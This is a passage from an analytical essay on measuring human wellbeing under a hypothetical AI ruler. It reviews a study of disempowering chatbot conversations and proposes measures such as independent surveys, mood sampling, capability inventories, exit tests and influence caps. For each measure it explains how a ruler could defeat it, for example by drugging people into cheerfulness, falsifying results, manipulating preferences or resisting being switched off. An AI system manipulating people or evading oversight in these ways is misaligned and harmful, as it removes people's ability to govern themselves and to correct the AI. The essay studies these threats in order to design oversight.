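In economics, an externality is a cost that one party imposes on another without paying for it. In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) calls this kind of influence a "manipulation externality". Manipulation alters the preferences by which people judge what has happened to them, whereas people who live next to a smoky factory can still tell that the smoke is bad. Perrier excludes preference changes that come from a person's own learning or from public information. This exception could be hard to apply under AI rule, because the AI systems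 might supply most of the public information.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, conclude that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose AI. They would judge a system by standards suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant, and have the people affected negotiate and agree on them. We already judge doctors partly this way. A doctor who hands out opioids may have very satisfied patients and still be a bad doctor. A standard for guardians could forbid changing what people want to make them easier to please, and an assessor could apply it even if everyone was content. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues have in mind many AI systems, each following norms that people have agreed on. Under custodial AI rule, nobody could make the ruler keep to the agreement.

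### Approval ratings for an AI assistant

People already rate AI systems that influence them. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, in one week of December 2025. They looked for three kinds of "disempowerment potential". A conversation might give the user false beliefs, for instance by agreeing that her neighbours are spying on her. She might let the AI make her moral judgements, such as whether her partner is a bad person. Or she might let it make personal decisions for her, for instance by sending a break-up message exactly as the AI wrote it.

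Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs. Moderate or severe risk of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (under 1%).

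They then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or a thumbs down. For all three kinds, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation.

Some of these conversations also contained signs of actual harm. Users who had apparently come to believe something false gave more thumbs up than average. Users who had acted or judged against their own values gave far fewer, probably because many of them had noticed and said they regretted it. A ruler that depended on such ratings would therefore have a reason to avoid harms that people notice, but little reason to avoid misleading them successfully.

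The study mostly measures the potential for harm. A conversation can count because the user lets the AI judge her marriage, even if the AI's advice is good. Signs of actual harm were rarer, at 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and 0.018% for actions. However, many users who regret following the AI's advice won't return to say so.

The ratings are also limited because users gave them at the time, not months later, and only some users rate conversations at all. Nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. People who bring personal troubles to an AI might be more grateful than programmers are, but the pattern held within every subject area, so this can't be the whole explanation. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have a lasting wish to defer to someone else.

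Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, all the data come from the company's own product, and other versions of Claude classified the conversations. When checked against a human's ratings, over 95% of the classifications were within one level. That is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. Other researchers can reuse the published instructions but can't examine the private conversations. Some of the findings are unflattering to the company, which makes deliberate bias less of a worry.

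Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores answers by what people are likely to prefer and is used to train AI assistants. The model picked the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 invented prompts. This did not much change the share of disempowering answers. On this evidence, training an AI to please people doesn't necessarily make it more manipulative, but it doesn't reliably prevent manipulation either.

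Elena's loss would also fall outside their definition. They count a person as empowered within her situation if her beliefs are accurate, her value judgements are her own and her actions fit her values. They accept that a prisoner can meet this standard, and Elena probably does too. An AI ruler could therefore do well on their measure while holding all the power. They treat the loss of human influence over society as a separate and more permanent kind of disempowerment.

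### Six measures and how a ruler could defeat them

An obvious first step is to compare the ruler's survey with an independent one. If interviewers who don't work for the ruler get much lower scores, people were probably hiding something or the ruler altered the results. But independence is hard to arrange when the systems supply the interviewers' food, homes and computers. Even an honest survey would record lowered expectations as satisfaction.

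Moods sampled during the day depend less on people's expectations than their scores for life as a whole do. If those scores rise and sampled moods don't, the rise probably doesn't come from better lives. A ruler could defeat this measure with a drug that kept everyone mildly cheerful. If the ruler knew that people would be judging it by their moods, it would have the same real-time objective that led Bob's AI to convert him.

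An inventory of capabilities can also reveal losses that people no longer feel because a ruler has made them content while reducing what they can do. Assessors could check whether people can move house, refuse treatment, publish criticism and get a decision changed. They should test this in practice, because a right on paper may not work. For example, volunteers could apply to move to another city and record how long it took and who, if anyone, refused them.

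The power to contest decisions is the hardest item to check. Suppose people appeal against 1,000 decisions and win 400. The systems may have been bound by the results, or they may have given way in cases they didn't care about. On Sparrow's account, it matters whether people can win when the AI would rather they didn't. The strongest test would be to overrule the systems on something they would resist, such as switching them off. A failed attempt would show that the systems held power, but they might not allow another, and a successful one might only mean that they had chosen to give way.

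Giving people a real and informed chance to leave would provide evidence from their behavior. It would also come close to Elster's test, since a person who stays when she could go is not staying out of necessity. There would have to be somewhere to go, such as a country that still governed itself. Even if nearly everyone stayed, many might do so because the other country had no good hospitals, and others would stay because their children were there. A fairer test would offer similar comforts in both places and let people try a year away before deciding. A ruler could defeat it by keeping the free country poor or lying about conditions there. And if people could leave whenever they liked, taking what they needed to live well, the ruler would no longer hold all the decisive power over them, so a full version of this test would partly end the arrangement it was meant to assess.

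People who remember life before the takeover can notice losses that their grandchildren can't. But they may idealise the past, as the accident victims did, and they will eventually die. If Elena was 30 at the takeover and lives to 100, she can testify for 70 years. Assessors could reduce both problems by asking people before the takeover what they value about governing themselves, and storing copies of the answers where the systems can't alter them. Later generations should treat these answers as evidence and not as orders, or they would be like the man whose AI kept him a poet.

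Kanwal and Tran propose a limit on influence itself. They compare people's expected preferences under the AI with what those preferences would have been under a baseline, such as life without it. In words,

gap in year t = distance between expected preferences under the AI and under the baseline.

The AI must keep the gap below a cap in every year, and the sum of the yearly gaps within a fixed budget. Suppose people's wish for self-government would have stayed at 6 out of 10 without the AI, but falls by 0.2 a year under it. The gap is 0.2 in the first year, 0.4 in the second and 1.0 in the fifth. The five gaps add up to 3.0, so with a cap of 1 and a budget of 3, the AI would reach both limits by the end of the fifth year.

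This would detect a slow change that never shows up in satisfaction scores. The main difficulty is the baseline, because once everyone lives under the systems, nobody can observe how preferences would have developed without them, and the ruler may be the only one able to estimate this. A limit on averages can also miss changes that cancel out. If the systems made half the population want power more and the other half want it less, the average wish for power could stay at 6.

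A strict limit would also rule out some good influence. It might have forbidden the government programme in Andhra Pradesh, which quickly changed what the village women wanted. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is not enough where people's existing preferences reflect harms such as discrimination or addiction. Another of their constraints, that an AI should not increase people's factual errors, helps to distinguish good influence from bad. The women had learned something true about their water, whereas Bob had come to believe things that were false. This constraint would not help with a ruler that changed people's desires without changing their beliefs.

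The measures are more useful together, because each manipulation should affect some more than others. If people report high satisfaction but leave when they can, they were probably hiding discontent. If satisfaction and mood both rise while the inventory shows fewer real options, people may have adapted, or the systems may have changed their desires. A gap between the new generation and the witnesses would suggest that expectations had changed. A ruler would have to falsify all the measures consistently, which is much harder than raising one score.

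An AI ruler might be able to shape the answers even when others do the measuring. Perrier notes that an institution overseeing AI systems would have to distinguish a good outcome from behaviour that only imitates one, although the systems might be far more capable than the institution. The assessors would need records, laboratories and income that the ruler couldn't take away, which would give them some power of their own. The measurements would therefore be most reliable where the ruler's control was least complete. Much of the work would have to begin before any takeover, while people could still collect a baseline and object to what they found.

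### Scoring three populations

Even if the measurements were reliable, we would still have to decide how to combine them. Three invented populations, each scored from 0 to 10, illustrate the problem. In the Guarded State, AI systems that nobody can overrule provide for everyone. The Poor Commune governs itself and its members are cheerful, but they have little schooling or medical care. The Grumbling Republic is a middling democracy where people complain a lot. Political power has its own column and is not counted in the capability score.

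| Population | Satisfaction | Capabilities | Power to contest decisions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded State | 9 | 8 | 1 | 6.0 |
| Poor Commune | 8 | 2 | 7 | 5.7 |
| Grumbling Republic | 6 | 5 | 5 | 5.3 |

By the average, the Guarded State does best and the Republic worst.

In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, Ruan (2026) values an AI system or institution by how much it adds to people's lasting capability to flourish. The theory sets minimum levels, or floors, for basic wellbeing, agency, fair distribution and the natural environment. The agency floor includes freedom from manipulation, meaningful consent, a way out and the right to appeal to a human. Institutions may openly trade one good for another above the floors, but the theory restricts such trades below them, so high scores cannot easily make up for very low ones.

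If a society must score at least 3 in every column of the table, the Guarded State fails on power and the Commune fails on capabilities. Only the Republic passes, although it has the lowest average.

Averaging would also reward a manipulative ruler. Suppose AI systems take over the Republic, cut people's power to contest decisions from 5 to 2, and persuade them to expect so little that satisfaction rises from 6 to 10. Capabilities stay at 5. The average rises from 5.3 to 5.7, so the takeover counts as an improvement. With a floor of 3, the Republic fails however high satisfaction goes. But if the systems cut power only to 3 and raised satisfaction to 9, the average would again be 5.7 and the Republic would pass. A floor limits how much a ruler can take away, but above it the ruler can still offset losses by inflating satisfaction.

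The result also depends on where the floor is set. If it were 1 instead of 3, all three populations would pass and the Guarded State would rank first again. Ruan does not think a formula can set the level, and would leave it to constitutional, democratic, professional and community decisions. Under custodial AI rule, people could make such decisions but not enforce them.

A sharp cut-off also fails a population that scores 2.9 for power and passes one that scores 3.0, though their members would hardly notice the difference. Ruan mentions steep penalties as an alternative to hard floors. One simple penalty is to multiply the three numbers and take the cube root. The Guarded State then gets 4.2, the Commune 4.8 and the Republic 5.3, so the order given by the average is reversed and no cut-off is needed. The penalty is fairly mild, though, and a ruler could still make up for a population's loss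 of power by raising its satisfaction enough.

Floors cause more trouble when every alternative is bad. In one passage, Ruan counts an AI intervention as net-positive only if it breaches no floor. An AI guardian that saved humanity from extinction but took all political power would fail this test, even though extinction is worse. Elsewhere, Ruan objects to interventions that push people below a floor. That wording seems better, because it would allow a kind AI to replace a cruel dictator whose subjects already had no power. But it would still count against the guardian if the people it saved from extinction had governed themselves before. For that case the rule needs an exception, or at least a comparison with what would otherwise happen.

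An agency floor that is meant to protect people whose preferences may have been altered has to rest on something besides their present preferences. Perrier, for example, calls a right non-fungible if the person herself thinks no amount of goods would make up for a change in it. Elena might have refused any payment for her share in self-government when she was 30, but be willing to give it up for a better kiln at 55. On this definition, her adaptation would have made the right fungible.

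A hedonist will ignore the third column, while someone who thinks Elena is well off but unfree can use the agency floor to test whether the arrangement is acceptable. Both could use the table if the assessors published the scores separately. Ruan also recommends this and treats any combined score as secondary. An average of 6.0 could mean 6 in every column, but separate scores of 9, 8 and 1 show what people in the Guarded State have and what they lack.
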